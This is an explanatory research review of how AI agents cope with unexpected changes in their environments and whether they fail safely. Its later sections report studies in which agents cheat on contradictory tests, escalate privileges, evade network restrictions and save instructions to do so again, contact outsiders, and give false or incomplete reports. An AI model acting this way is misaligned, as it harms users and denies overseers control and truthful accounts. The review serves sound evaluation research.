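To find out why agents failed, Singh and colleagues reran the Endless Terminals tasks with an instruction that stated exactly what had changed but gave no advice on how to respond. The disclosure gain is the success rate with this information minus the success rate without it. If a model's success rate drops from 90% to 60% and rises to 81% when the model is told of the change, its adaptation gap is 30 points and its disclosure gain is 21 points, so disclosure recovers 70% of the loss.

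Disclosure recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, ranging from 59.2% to 82.1%, so most of the loss came from not knowing what had changed, and a smaller part from being unable to work around it. But with disclosure, the agent learns both that something has changed and the cause before it has committed to a plan or used any of its 32 turns.

For individual runs, GPT-5.5 judged whether the agent recognized that something was unexpected, diagnosed the cause well enough to fix it, and revised its method so that it got past the obstacle. As agents, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognized the change about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs. But GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% of runs and successfully revised its method in 77.5%, while Grok-4.20 did so in 55.3% and 47.1%. Grok-4.20 also repeated a failed approach at least once in 40.7% of its runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5.

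The difference in revision is partly true by definition, since a revision counts only if it clears the obstacle, and clearing the obstacle is most of what success requires. The difference in diagnosis is more informative, but the judge had access to what AGNI had changed and whether the run had passed, which may have affected its labels despite instructions to rely on visible evidence. It was also grading its own model's runs.

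One altered task shows how an agent can recognize a problem and still not fix it. The agent had to restore lost edits to a website, including an updated biography, using the version-control program Git. AGNI set Git to settle a conflict by reusing an old decision that kept the outdated biography, and to mark the conflict as resolved. In two runs, Kimi-2.6 read the file and recognized the old text. It retrieved the update from the project's history in one run, but in the other it accepted Git's "resolved" status and declared the edits restored.

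In SAIL-ON, characterizing a change did not significantly help agents adapt. In the terminal-agent study, every model succeeded more often in runs where it diagnosed the cause before revising its method (96% against 68% for GPT-5.5, and 64% against 20% for Grok-4.20). Some of this difference may arise because some changes are easier both to diagnose and to overcome. The diagnostic tasks also differed, since a SAIL-ON agent had to name a type from the novelty hierarchy, while a terminal agent has to find the particular setting causing the trouble.

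### More reasoning and more training

Singh and colleagues varied how much three models reasoned between actions, and more reasoning helped two of them. When GPT-5.4-mini went from low to high effort, its success on altered tasks rose from 41.5% to 61.9%, and its adaptation gap shrank from 44.0 to 32.6 points. GPT-OSS-120B improved from 22.2% to 35.3%, but its gap shrank by only 4 points because it also got better at the original tasks. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort, with 74.7%, and fell to 70.8% at high effort.

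Singh and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning with a reward for passing the grader. Each trained version in the table used 8,000 training tasks. The figures are success rates in percent on Endless Terminals tasks not used in training.

| Training | Original tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 7.1 |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9 | 11.1 |
| Ordinary tasks, plus predicting the terminal's output | 68.7 | 26.3 |
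| Half ordinary tasks, half altered versions of other tasks | 56.2 | 27.6 |
| Half ordinary tasks, half altered versions of the same tasks | 59.8 | 29.5 |
| The same, with the model stating the purpose of each action | 64.3 | 37.9 |

Training on ordinary tasks raised both success rates but widened the gap between them from 29 to 46 points. Training on altered tasks more than doubled success on altered tests. Training a model to predict what the terminal would print also more than doubled it, even though that model never trained on an altered task, possibly because an agent that has learned to predict its surroundings can notice when a result differs from what it predicted, much as HYDRA compares each shot with its forecast.

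In the last row, the model had to label every command with a purpose, such as "inspect", "diagnose" or "verify". Rewarding the labels worked less well. One version rewarded new attempts at a fix after the model had labeled an action as diagnosis or revision. The model then appeared to diagnose more often but did not find more causes. The share of failures soon followed by such a label rose from 31.5% to 88.2%, but the share of commands that failed also rose, from 17.0% to 41.2%, and success on altered tasks fell to 25.1%.

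AGNI produced the changes used in both practice and testing, so the gains mostly show preparation for the kinds of changes AGNI makes. Chollet would call this robustness to known unknowns. On altered tasks from TB-Lite, a collection the model had not practiced on, the success rate rose only from 2.7% with ordinary practice to 5.0% with practice on paired altered tasks.

### How the choice of tasks shapes the gap

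AGNI's filters and sampling determine the size of the adaptation gap, so the gap does not estimate how often changes in real use make agents fail. AGNI excludes changes that leave the old solution working. These harmless changes are probably most of the changes to software, so excluding them makes agents look more fragile than they would be in ordinary work. AGNI also requires GPT-5.5 to succeed at least once, which removes the hardest changes and all the impossible ones and makes agents look better.

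Singh and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini and a weaker model, Ministral-14B, to sort the pairs by the difficulty of the original task and by how much the change hurt performance. They then sampled from the combinations of these groups to cover the whole range. This suits a comparison of models, but a different mixture of mild and severe changes would have produced a different average gap. GPT-5.5 rated 72% of the changes as 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of how plausibly they could occur in practice. However, GPT-5.5 had also invented the changes, and a plausible change may still be rare.

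The filters removed every task that GPT-5.5 could not solve in eight attempts, which raises its score relative to the other models. But the changes target assumptions from its own runs, which may lower it. The net effect is unknown, so small differences between GPT-5.5 and the other models mean little.

The grader also checks only the outcome. In one task, the successful agent got a package installer working by deleting a restriction from the computer's system-wide settings, and the test did not check whether anyone had wanted the restriction there.

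The models in the study are no longer the strongest available. Its version of GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and several versions of GPT-6. Results on other tests suggest that the newest models would do considerably better on AGNI's tasks.

### Planted solutions that agents ignore

AGNI's agents often encountered evidence and failed to use it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested this with evidence that should have been impossible to overlook. They put a complete solution in the agent's environment and recorded whether the agent saw the solution and whether it then opened or ran it. For terminal and programming tasks, the solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working directory. For AppWorld, a set of everyday chores in simulated apps, it was a command described as one that "returns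 the complete solution to this task".

They tested GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning with extra training on terminal tasks. The table shows the range across the three models.

| Tasks | Agent saw the solution | Agent opened or ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% of runs | 37–50% of runs |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

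Engländer and colleagues used GLM-4.7 to check whether the agents had missed the value of the solutions they saw or had understood it and declined to cheat. GLM-4.7 reviewed the agents' reasoning in the three turns after each sighting and found no case in which an agent rejected the solution as a possible trap. When GPT-OSS-120B ignored a solution on Terminal-Bench, it did not mention the solution in 50.0% of cases, mentioned it without any plan to look at it in 44.6%, and stated a preference for its own approach in 4.9%. When GLM-4.7 was itself the agent on AppWorld, it did not mention the solution in 99.6% of the cases where it ignored one.

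This suggests inattention but does not prove it. The judge had no category for an agent that thought using the solution would be dishonest, and agents might not write down their reasons. When the researchers told GPT-OSS-120B to find and run the file, it did so in 95% of runs, but an agent that had avoided the solution out of honesty would also use it once told to.

Two other experiments suggest that inattention explains most of the result for these models. In one, a message asked the agent only to consider whether anything it had seen was relevant. The message gave no permission to use a solution, yet the rate of use rose from 37% to 53%. In the other, the file was called "README.md", a name programmers give to introductory notes. An agent has no moral reason to leave a file of that name unopened, but the rate stayed at about 37%.

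The test may work less well with newer models. If developers train a model not to exploit leaked answers, it will ignore the file for a good reason and get the same low score. A fairer version would plant something that an honest worker should use, such as a note from a colleague that a command has changed.

How developers set up an agent affects what it pays attention to. On SWE-Bench, a file-editing tool made agents more successful overall but less likely to examine a solution they had come across. On Terminal-Bench, agents told to investigate every file they discovered used planted solutions most often and also had the highest success rate on the original tasks, 44.5% compared with 40.0% for the basic instruction. Three attempts to teach the habit of investigating by training agents to imitate selected runs failed. Singh and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning, perhaps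 because their altered tasks rewarded the model only when it dealt with the unexpected change.

### Hidden rules that shift without notice

In AGNI, the change is present from the start, whereas in *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) the agent first learns a rule, which is then changed without notice. This is closer to a SAIL-ON trial. The agent handles a series of cases in a setting such as finance or cybersecurity. For each case it receives several numbers and chooses among four actions, from mild to drastic. A hidden rule determines the best action from only some of the numbers. The agent knows that the rule belongs to one of four families, such as adding up several factors or applying them in order of priority.

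Before each batch of cases, the agent can make up test cases and see the reward for every action. At some point, the rule that determines these rewards changes, replacing one factor with another and reversing the effect of a third. The agent can discover the change by testing again or infer it from falling rewards.

The main score gives 0 for random choices and 100 for the best possible ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash came first of eight models with 67.3, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 61.9 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 52.9. The small and much older Llama 3.1 8B scored lowest, at 8.1. A separate score compared the true changes with those implied by the agent's answers before and after the shift. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 63.7% on this measure and GPT-6 Sol 47.6%, while GPT-6 Luna, a smaller related model, reached 10.0%.

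How an agent used its tests mattered more than how many it ran. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash tested 113 different cases on average and, after the shift, repeated more of its earlier tests than any other model, but it scored lower than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which tested 88.

Wang, Lai and colleagues repeated the trials with a rule that never changed. The average score rose by 6.2 points, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score rose by 14.7. GPT-6 Sol barely improved, so the unannounced shift had hardly lowered its score, although it could name less than half of what had changed. Its main difficulty was learning the initial rule. The weakest models also barely improved, because they had hardly learned the original rule.

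These comparisons cannot separate the effect of failing to notice the rule change from the effect of having to learn a second rule from the same limited number of cases. Separating them would require announcing the change, as the informed version of NovPhy does, and none of the four settings in the main experiments does this.

In another setting, agents could review all their completed cases, which the standard version hides. This raised the average score by 9.4 points. The researchers conclude that models use evidence better than they gather it. The standard scores may therefore understate what an agent could do at work, where it can usually keep a record of past cases.

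### Games with unstated rules

The interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 also require an agent to gather its own evidence. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and has a few possible actions. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a lesson, and later levels combine elements introduced in earlier ones. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people, so blind trial and error lowers the score even when it succeeds.

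Other companies' models have now also essentially solved these games. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% in November 2026. In July, GPT-5.6 had scored 7.78%. GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on its harness, so the highest scores probably come from models using their providers' systems for managing memory.

Smaller models are far behind, even when they do well at static puzzles. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small solved 81.7% of ARC-AGI-2, which gives all the examples at the start, but scored 2.55% on the games in ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored only slightly higher on ARC-AGI-2, at 83.9%, but reached 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3. Working out a rule from given examples is apparently quite different from finding out which examples are needed.

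ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, using its provider's harness, took fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In its notes, it recorded each game's object positions, rules and planned moves in a shorthand of its own. In a different harness that let it run code, it wrote programs for individual games. For a maze with moving guards, these included a program that compared its predictions with what it observed.

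Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that current language-model agents explore at random rather than out of curiosity. A model's weights stay fixed while it works, so new observations change what it takes into account but not how it predicts. In their view, a curious agent must predict how its environment will respond, improve those predictions from experience, choose actions for what it can learn from them, and retain what it learns. They allow the predictions to be stored outside the model, for example as written hypotheses. Astra's notes and programs seem to meet much of that standard. It is less clear whether Astra chose its actions in order to learn, because a player trying only to win also has to explore at first.

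ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed goals and mechanics in which the same action always has the same effect, and that they do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. Because learning the rules is a known part of the task, the high scores are weaker evidence that the same models will start checking whether a familiar command still works as expected.

### Tests of improvised tool use

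Several tests take away a tool and record what the agent does instead. In *Hell or High Water* (2025), a message told agents that a function was unavailable and that they should try a different one, but they still could not reliably find a backup plan. *When Tools Fail* (2026) makes tools fail at fixed points in a task to compare how efficiently different agents search for another route. It contrasts an agent that retries a broken tool until it gives up with one that switches to an alternative.

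*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) sorts agents' responses to a broken tool into switching to the designated substitute, using another tool for a different action, retrying, refusing, and anything else. Gemini 3 Pro and a large Qwen model chose the substitute more than 77% of the time, while the older GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so less than 45% of the time. Choosing the substitute takes little improvisation, because the test designer supplied it. An agent that found its own way around the problem with another tool would score worse than one that used the substitute.

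Tests of creative tool use come closer to measuring how agents respond to unanticipated changes. *EscapeBench* (2024) placed agents in room-escape games where they had to use objects in unusual ways. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) contains about 14,000 household problems built from a list of objects, their parts and the physical properties of each part. The model has to choose the right object and the right part of it. For example, it can open a sealed box with the tip of a key, which is hard and sharp. On average, ten models chose the right object in 51% of problems, but both the right object and the right part in only 19%. Qwen3-32B did best on this combined measure with 26%, while GPT-5.2 scored 18%.

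The models did worse when they had to request each object's description. On a sample of the problems, GPT-5.2's score fell from 14.2% to 8.3%. It took only 2.6 turns on average, and when it chose the wrong object, it had inspected the right one in 8.3% of cases. Like the agents that ignored planted solutions, it settled on an approach after little exploration.

A model could score low on this test and still be inventive, because the test accepts only one answer to each problem, while an agent at work can use any solution that works. GPT-5.2 generated the problems, and a language model checked that no other object or part offered a better solution. A judge later preferred the official answer to the models' wrong answers more than 95% of the time, but the judge had also seen the official justification. None of the ten models is among the current leaders, and none had to carry out its idea and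 deal with the result.

### Telling improvisation from recall

Knowing whether an agent invented a workaround or remembered it helps predict how the agent will handle a fault that nobody has written about, though the distinction does not affect the task at hand.

Some of AGNI's successes look like recall. In one task, a script would not start because its first line ended in an invisible extra character. GPT-5.4-mini identified Windows line endings as a likely cause and ran the script with another command, which worked. Programmers have discussed this fault and its remedy online for decades. The agent adapted by changing its method after the failure, but the run is poor evidence that it could have devised the remedy itself.

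Qian and colleagues found that models did better with common ways to repurpose an object than with rare ones, as one would expect if the models relied on recall. But the rare uses were often less natural, so people might find them harder too. Testing human volunteers on the same problems would show whether the models' scores drop more from common to rare uses than people's do.

Stronger evidence would come from experiments that change one fact and check whether the agent's response changes to match. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, propose this approach to distinguish revision from repeated search. A system that fails at first and later finds the right answer may have corrected the faulty part of its idea, or it may have kept guessing. A system that revises should respond to relevant changes and ignore irrelevant ones, alter only the part of its plan that the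 new evidence contradicts, and do so consistently. Evaluators should also fix the number of attempts in advance, so that a system cannot succeed by guessing more often.

An evaluator could adapt one of AGNI's tasks to test whether an agent diagnoses a fault or gives a stock response to the error message. In the original task, the agent has to start a server in the background, but AGNI has blocked "nohup", the command that usually keeps a program running after the user logs out. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini read the log, identified the blocked command and started the server without it. The evaluator could build a second version with the same error message but a different cause, such as a folder in which the server is not allowed to write. An agent that diagnosed the fault would drop "nohup" only in the original version, while one with a stock response would drop it in both.

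That experiment tests whether the agent can diagnose the problem, but the agent might still recall the remedy from memory. Amayuelas and colleagues stress the need to separate what an agent already knew from what it learned during the task. An easy check is to give the same model the error message beforehand, without access to the computer, and have it list possible workarounds many times. If the solution it later uses appears in any of those lists, recall is enough to explain its success.

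The most convincing case would be a solution that depends on facts found only in the test. Suppose an evaluator invents a dozen commands with arbitrary effects, lets the agent learn them on routine jobs, and then disables one it needs. If the agent gets the same result by combining two others it has never used together, it cannot have read about that combination. The evaluator would also have to count failed attempts, because an agent that tries all 110 ordered pairs of the remaining eleven commands will find the right one without understanding what the commands do.

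## Whether agents stay safe when something in their environment breaks

An agent that finds its own way around a fault can do damage in the process, and an adaptation score would not show it, because such scores measure how many tasks the agent completes. Suppose two agents each complete 90 of 100 tasks after a change, so both score 90%. One leaves a note that the job is unfinished each time it fails. The other erases the only copy of a customer database during one of its failures.

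Some measures of reliability also fail to account for harm. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define fault robustness as the success rate when tools fail divided by the success rate when they work, capped at 1. An agent that maintained its success rate by switching off a security check would get a perfect score. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, propose a "graceful degradation score" equal to the weighted share of subtasks that the agent completes, so causing harm does not lower it.

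Rabanser and colleagues measure harm separately, with a safety score equal to

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of the violations),

where a violation counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1 depending on its severity. They leave this score out of their overall average, which could otherwise hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. But the safety score is an average too. An agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of tasks scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99, and an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. Evaluators should therefore also publish the number of severe violations.

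### Signs of safe failure that an evaluator can check

An evaluator can check each element of safe failure against a record of the agent's run.

- **Stopping or asking.** The record shows whether the agent kept changing things after it had clear evidence that it could not do the task properly. The order of its actions matters too. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, describe agents that had to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Some canceled first, then found no suitable seat and said so, which left the traveler with no flight at all.
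- **Permissions.** The evaluator needs a list of what the agent may do and a complete record of what it did. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, record both the agent's terminal commands and its built-in file tools, because the built-in tools never pass through the terminal.
- **Lasting effects.** The evaluator compares the computer before and after the run and asks whether someone could restore the earlier state. A changed setting is easy to reverse, but a deleted file with no other copy is gone, and nobody can take back an email.
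- **Truthful reporting.** The evaluator compares the agent's final message with the record and looks for omissions as well as false statements.

OpenAI (2025) asks for similar conduct in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. It wants them to control side effects, express uncertainty, stay within bounds and ask when an action depends on a guess about the user's intent. But it does not want agents to ask about everything. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, they should fill in unstated details themselves.

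### Seven everyday errors

The most direct evidence comes from *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026), which defines a "meltdown" as unsafe behavior in response to an ordinary error when nobody is trying to mislead the agent. (Khanal and colleagues use the same word for an agent that starts to loop incoherently.) Jha and colleagues gave agents simple requests inside an isolated computer, simulating one error per run, and also ran the same tasks without the error.

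Most runs used four agent systems (OpenAI Codex, Magentic-One, HAL Generalist Agent and Claw Code) with eight models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. GPT-5 accounted for a little under half of the runs. A small pilot added Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

The researchers sorted what they observed into 13 behaviors in five groups: searching far beyond the task, giving misleading reports, contacting outsiders without authorization, weakening or evading security limits, and accessing or disclosing private information. For each behavior, a language model recorded its severity, whether the agent had planned, attempted or completed it, and whether the agent's final message disclosed it.

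Of 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (65%) contained at least one behavior of medium or high severity. Those runs averaged two such behaviors each. The table gives the rates for each error, excluding the pilot.

| Request | Error | Runs with medium- or high-severity behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Analyze data at a web address | The site refuses because of too many requests | 91.7% |
| Report a value from a protected file | Only an administrator can read the file | 89.4% |
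| Summarize a file | The file does not exist | 80.6% |
| Summarize a file | The agent lacks permission to read it | 80.0% |
| Analyze data on a named person's website | The page does not exist | 69.5% |
| Summarize a web page | Part of the page is missing | 14.4% |
| Run a script | Software that the script needs is missing | 10.6% |

The runs without errors looked very different. In 406 successful ones, the grader found one behavior of medium severity and none of high severity.

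Agents disclosed 51% of the medium- and high-severity behaviors to the user. These behaviors include plans the agents never carried out, which they had less reason to mention, but they also left out 41% of the behaviors they completed. Some reports were false. In one run, the requested data file did not exist, and the agent downloaded the code of a search page instead. It calculated statistics from this code as if it were the data and reported a successful analysis.

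More reasoning did not help. Jha and colleagues ran GPT-5 at four levels of reasoning effort and saw unsafe behavior at all of them. Some kinds, such as evading remote access limits, generally became more frequent as effort rose. Five of the 13 behaviors also became steadily more common as OpenAI's models became larger or newer, though the researchers caution that they had relatively few runs for models other than GPT-5.

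### How far to trust the 65 percent

The 65% figure depends heavily on where the researchers drew the line between low and medium severity. An attempt can count as medium even if the computer blocked it, and some categories have no low grade. Even an agent that stops can be graded medium for unsafe advice if it tells the user which command would make an unreadable file readable, although the user is free to ignore it. In the 72 runs where GPT-5 lacked permission to read a file, the grader recorded such advice 42 times.

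The protected-file case is also debatable. The user asks for a value that only an administrator can read. If the computer lets the agent act as administrator without a password, some users would want it to, but the study counts this as privilege escalation. Other cases are less debatable. For example, in 480 runs with a missing web page, GPT-5 prepared or sent unrequested messages to outsiders 113 times, though the email tool only simulated sending.

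Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, graded all the runs. On 260 behaviors, it agreed with human experts about the type of behavior in 96.5% of cases and about its severity in 89.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded 150 runs with meltdowns, and the two models agreed that a meltdown had occurred in 82% of them. If GPT-5.4 mini had flagged all 150, applying that 82% rate to every run it flagged would lower the overall meltdown rate from 65% to about 53%, not counting runs that only Gemini would have flagged.

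The error-free runs show that the grader does not label every run unsafe, but they are an easy test because an agent that meets no error has no reason to do anything borderline. A harder test would use runs in which an agent met an error and human experts judged its response sensible.

The tasks are few and simple, and the rate of misbehavior ranges from 11% to 92% depending on the error. If the study had included only the missing software and the incomplete web page, it would have reported about 12%. Jha and colleagues call their findings a lower bound on what can happen in real use. That is fair for the variety of behaviors, since other errors would probably provoke other kinds, but the findings don't show that agents in ordinary work misbehave after at least 65% of errors.

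### One read-only folder, two verdicts

The same command could count as successful adaptation in one study and a severe violation in another. Singh and colleagues suggest that an agent that has to save a file in a read-only folder could adapt by restoring write access. But Jha and colleagues have a category for changing access controls, which covers an agent that alters permissions to make a protected resource easier to reach. Their guidance rates a successful change as high severity, except for narrow changes to content the agent itself made.

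Scoring the task and the limits separately can record both facts. The table applies to a grader that looks for the file only in the original folder.

| What the agent does | Adaptation score | Two axes, if it may change permissions | Two axes, if it may not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restores write access and saves the file | Success | Task done, limits kept | Task done, limits broken |
| Saves the file in another folder and says so | Failure | Task not done, limits kept | Task not done, limits kept |
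| Stops and asks | Failure | Task not done, limits kept | Task not done, limits kept |

Measuring whether agents stay within their limits, as well as whether they adapt, can reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent completes 80 of 100 tasks in which something in the environment breaks, but violates a limit in 30 of those 80, while another completes 55 and violates none. The first agent ranks higher on adaptation, but if only completions within the limits count, the second ranks higher, by 55 to 50.

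*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on business websites and reports completion under policy, the share of tasks an agent completes without breaking a rule. Three agents completed 24.3% of the tasks on average, but only 15.0% without breaking a rule. That second figure was 18.2% for tasks with one rule and 7.1% for tasks with five or more. The combined score is convenient, but it gives zero both to an agent that stops to ask and to one that finishes by breaking a rule, so it is better to publish completion and rule-following separately as well.

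The second axis requires the evaluator to decide whether the agent may change permissions on the folder, which AGNI's grader never has to do. The evaluator must also leave evidence of the answer where a careful agent would find it, perhaps in a note from the administrator, and decide whether anyone will reply if the agent asks. If the agent can find no evidence and nobody replies, the least risky choice seems to be to save the file in a folder it may use and report where it is.

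How the evaluator states the limits affects the result. Qu and colleagues gave coding agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of some passwords. When the request spelled out what the agent was allowed to touch, Claude Code never overstepped. When the researchers removed only that passage, it overstepped in 17.1% of runs. They conclude that a test that states the limits in full measures only whether an agent can read them, whereas at work an agent usually has to infer them. *SNARE* (2026), which builds on their work, found unauthorized extra actions in 19.51% of harmless tasks and notes that such runs count as successes in tests of task completion.

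*SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) addresses the same problem with pairs of simulated worlds that differ in a single fact about permission, such as whether someone has approved an action. It separately scores violations in the risky world, tasks completed safely in the risky world, and success in the harmless one, so an agent that avoids violations by never acting also has no successes. However, the agent only chooses among three prepared scripts and gets no feedback while a script runs, so the test cannot measure how it responds to a fault halfway through.

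### Tasks that nobody can complete

AGNI's tasks all have solutions, but other researchers have built tests in which stopping is the right response.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, alter the automatic tests of a programming task so that they contradict its written description. They tell the agent to follow the description, so it can pass the tests only by cheating. On software repairs with directly contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of tasks. On a set of simpler problems, its cheating rate fell from 92% under a loose instruction to 1% when it was told to stop and explain any flawed test.

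Letting agents end a software repair by flagging it for a human also reduced cheating. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and that of o3, an older OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. For the OpenAI models, at least, many of the failures apparently happened because the agents were repeatedly asked to try again and had no acceptable way to decline.

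Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, made tasks impossible by removing the tools that three strong models had all used to solve them. This produced 1,036 tasks. People checked 283 of them and confirmed that over 94% of those were impossible. Nine models then had to judge whether each task was feasible before starting. The rate at which they wrongly went ahead ranged from 23.5% (GPT-5.5) to 73.9% (the small model Qwen3.5-9B). These rates are high given that the models were instructed to look for the problem. But an agent that refused every task would get a perfect 0%, so this measure means little without the success rate on solvable tasks.

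To avoid rewarding agents that refuse everything, Liu and colleagues pair every impossible or unsafe task with a nearly identical one that the agent should complete. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. They tested 17 models on 263 pairs. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly, and Claude Opus 4.7 handled 59.4%. On average, models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should complete and 59.1% of those they should decline.

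On the tasks they should decline, the agents' runs divided as follows.

| | Told the user it was declining or needed clarification | Did not tell the user |
|---|---|---|
| Held back | 59.9% | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | 2.6% | 19.7% |

The 17.8% did no damage, but they left the user without an explanation. The 2.6% are the most dangerous, because the agent acted and then implied that it had not. When the reason to stop appeared only during the work, 74% of the failing agents had already received the evidence in a tool's output, but as in the AGNI trials, this was not enough to prevent the failure. The agents were also no more careful when an action would change something than when they only had to write a report.

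### A competent agent with the wrong goal

The agents above mostly pursued the right task by unacceptable means. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes a different failure, in which an agent stays competent after a change but pursues the wrong goal. The researchers used CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end. When they put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skillfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

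The reward had been correct throughout. In training, "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward, so nothing favored the intended goal. A test that measured only how well the agent avoided obstacles would have shown no problem. Placing the coin at random in as few as 2% of the training levels reduced the failure considerably.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, gave a language model examples of arithmetic problems in which it first had to ask for the values of two unknowns. When a problem had no unknowns, the model still asked a question. Asking is therefore a sign of good judgment only if the agent also refrains when it has no reason to ask.

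Later work looked for remedies. Trinh, Danesh and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help, which consistently improved its results. But when the agent's internal state determined when to ask, it asked only after making mistakes. The agent seemed to have no internal representation of the coin, so moving the coin did not make it more uncertain. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained agents on the levels where their regret was highest. This exposes cases where the two goals require different behavior, and it reduced the problem but did not always remove it.

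The cheating in ImpossibleBench looks similar, since code that passes the tests normally meets the description too. But GPT-5 nearly stopped cheating on the simpler problems when given strict instructions, and a CoinRun agent cannot take instructions. This suggests that the cheating comes more from a wrong priority, which instructions can correct, than from a fixed wrong goal.

### Whether persistence makes safe failure rarer

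Developers want agents that keep trying, and a simple calculation shows how training for persistence could discourage stopping. Suppose an agent meets an obstacle and the chance that the task is impossible is q. If it continues, it earns a reward of 1 if the task is possible (assuming it then succeeds) and loses c for the damage it does if not. If it stops, it earns r if the task was truly impossible and nothing otherwise. Stopping pays when q × r is greater than (1 − q) − q × c, or

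q > 1 ÷ (1 + r + c).

If the developer rewards only completed tasks, as Singh and colleagues did in their basic training on altered tasks, r and c are both zero. Stopping then never has a higher expected reward than continuing, even if the task is almost certainly impossible. With r = 0.5 and c = 1, stopping has the higher expected reward once the chance that the task is impossible exceeds 40%.

Several results suggest that pressure to continue increases unsafe behavior. In ImpossibleBench, allowing several submissions raised the average success rate on ordinary software repairs from 80% to 83%, but it also raised cheating on the impossible ones from 33% to 38%. Jha and colleagues' pilot compared Claude Code's normal mode with one that makes the agent persist until it reaches a goal. Across 40 runs in each mode, the grader recorded 39 medium- or high-severity behaviors in normal mode and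 52 in the persistent mode. That difference could be chance, but in one run the persistent mode overrode the agent's good decision to stop when a network restriction blocked its task. After the mode made it resume, the agent got around the restriction and saved instructions for doing so again. Its final report mentioned the workaround but not the saved instructions.

Longer runs give an agent more chances to recover and to do harm. The three agents that adapted best in Singh and colleagues' study took 1.4 to 2.2 more turns on altered tasks than on the originals, while the three that adapted worst took less than one extra turn. In the study of everyday errors, runs with unsafe behavior were also longer than those without. A fixed limit on length is a poor way to stop harmful runs while sparing useful ones. Jha and colleagues estimate that stopping every run after ten steps would have prevented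 20% of the meltdowns and cut short 11% of the successful error-free runs. With a limit of three steps, the figures would be 70% and 50%.

Other evidence shows that agents can become more restrained without becoming less useful. In Liu and colleagues' study, newer Claude models declined 13 percentage points more of the tasks they should decline than older ones did, and newer Gemini models declined 22 points more. Both also handled more pairs correctly. Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks but worse at declining the ones they should. Whether newer models become more restrained therefore seems to depend on how their developer trains them.

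The software around the model matters at least as much as the model itself. Qu and colleagues found that OpenHands, which asks before it continues, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for three products that are more permissive. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) measured both trust and task completion on the same errands. Fo, an agent with added guardrails, completed 71% of the errands and did nothing the user had not agreed to in 94% of the runs that contained a trap. The base models completed 50% to 64% of the errands and stayed within what the user had agreed to in 59% to 75% of the runs with a trap.

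Results differ on whether reasoning helps. Cheng and colleagues found that it consistently helped models recognize impossible tasks, but in the GPT-5 tests, reasoning did not make the model safer after everyday errors. One possible explanation is that Cheng's team asked models to judge whether tasks were feasible. GPT-5 was only given a task to finish, and may have used the extra reasoning to find ways to finish it.

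None of these studies isolates the effect of training for persistence. To do that, researchers could train two copies of one model on altered tasks. One copy would get only solvable tasks, while the other would also get some impossible ones and be rewarded for stopping and honestly reporting that it could not finish them. Researchers could then compare both copies on new solvable tasks, impossible tasks and errors like those Jha and colleagues studied. If the second copy recovered as often as the first and did less harm, developers would not have to give up persistence to make agents fail safely.

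## What unplanned events in real use show

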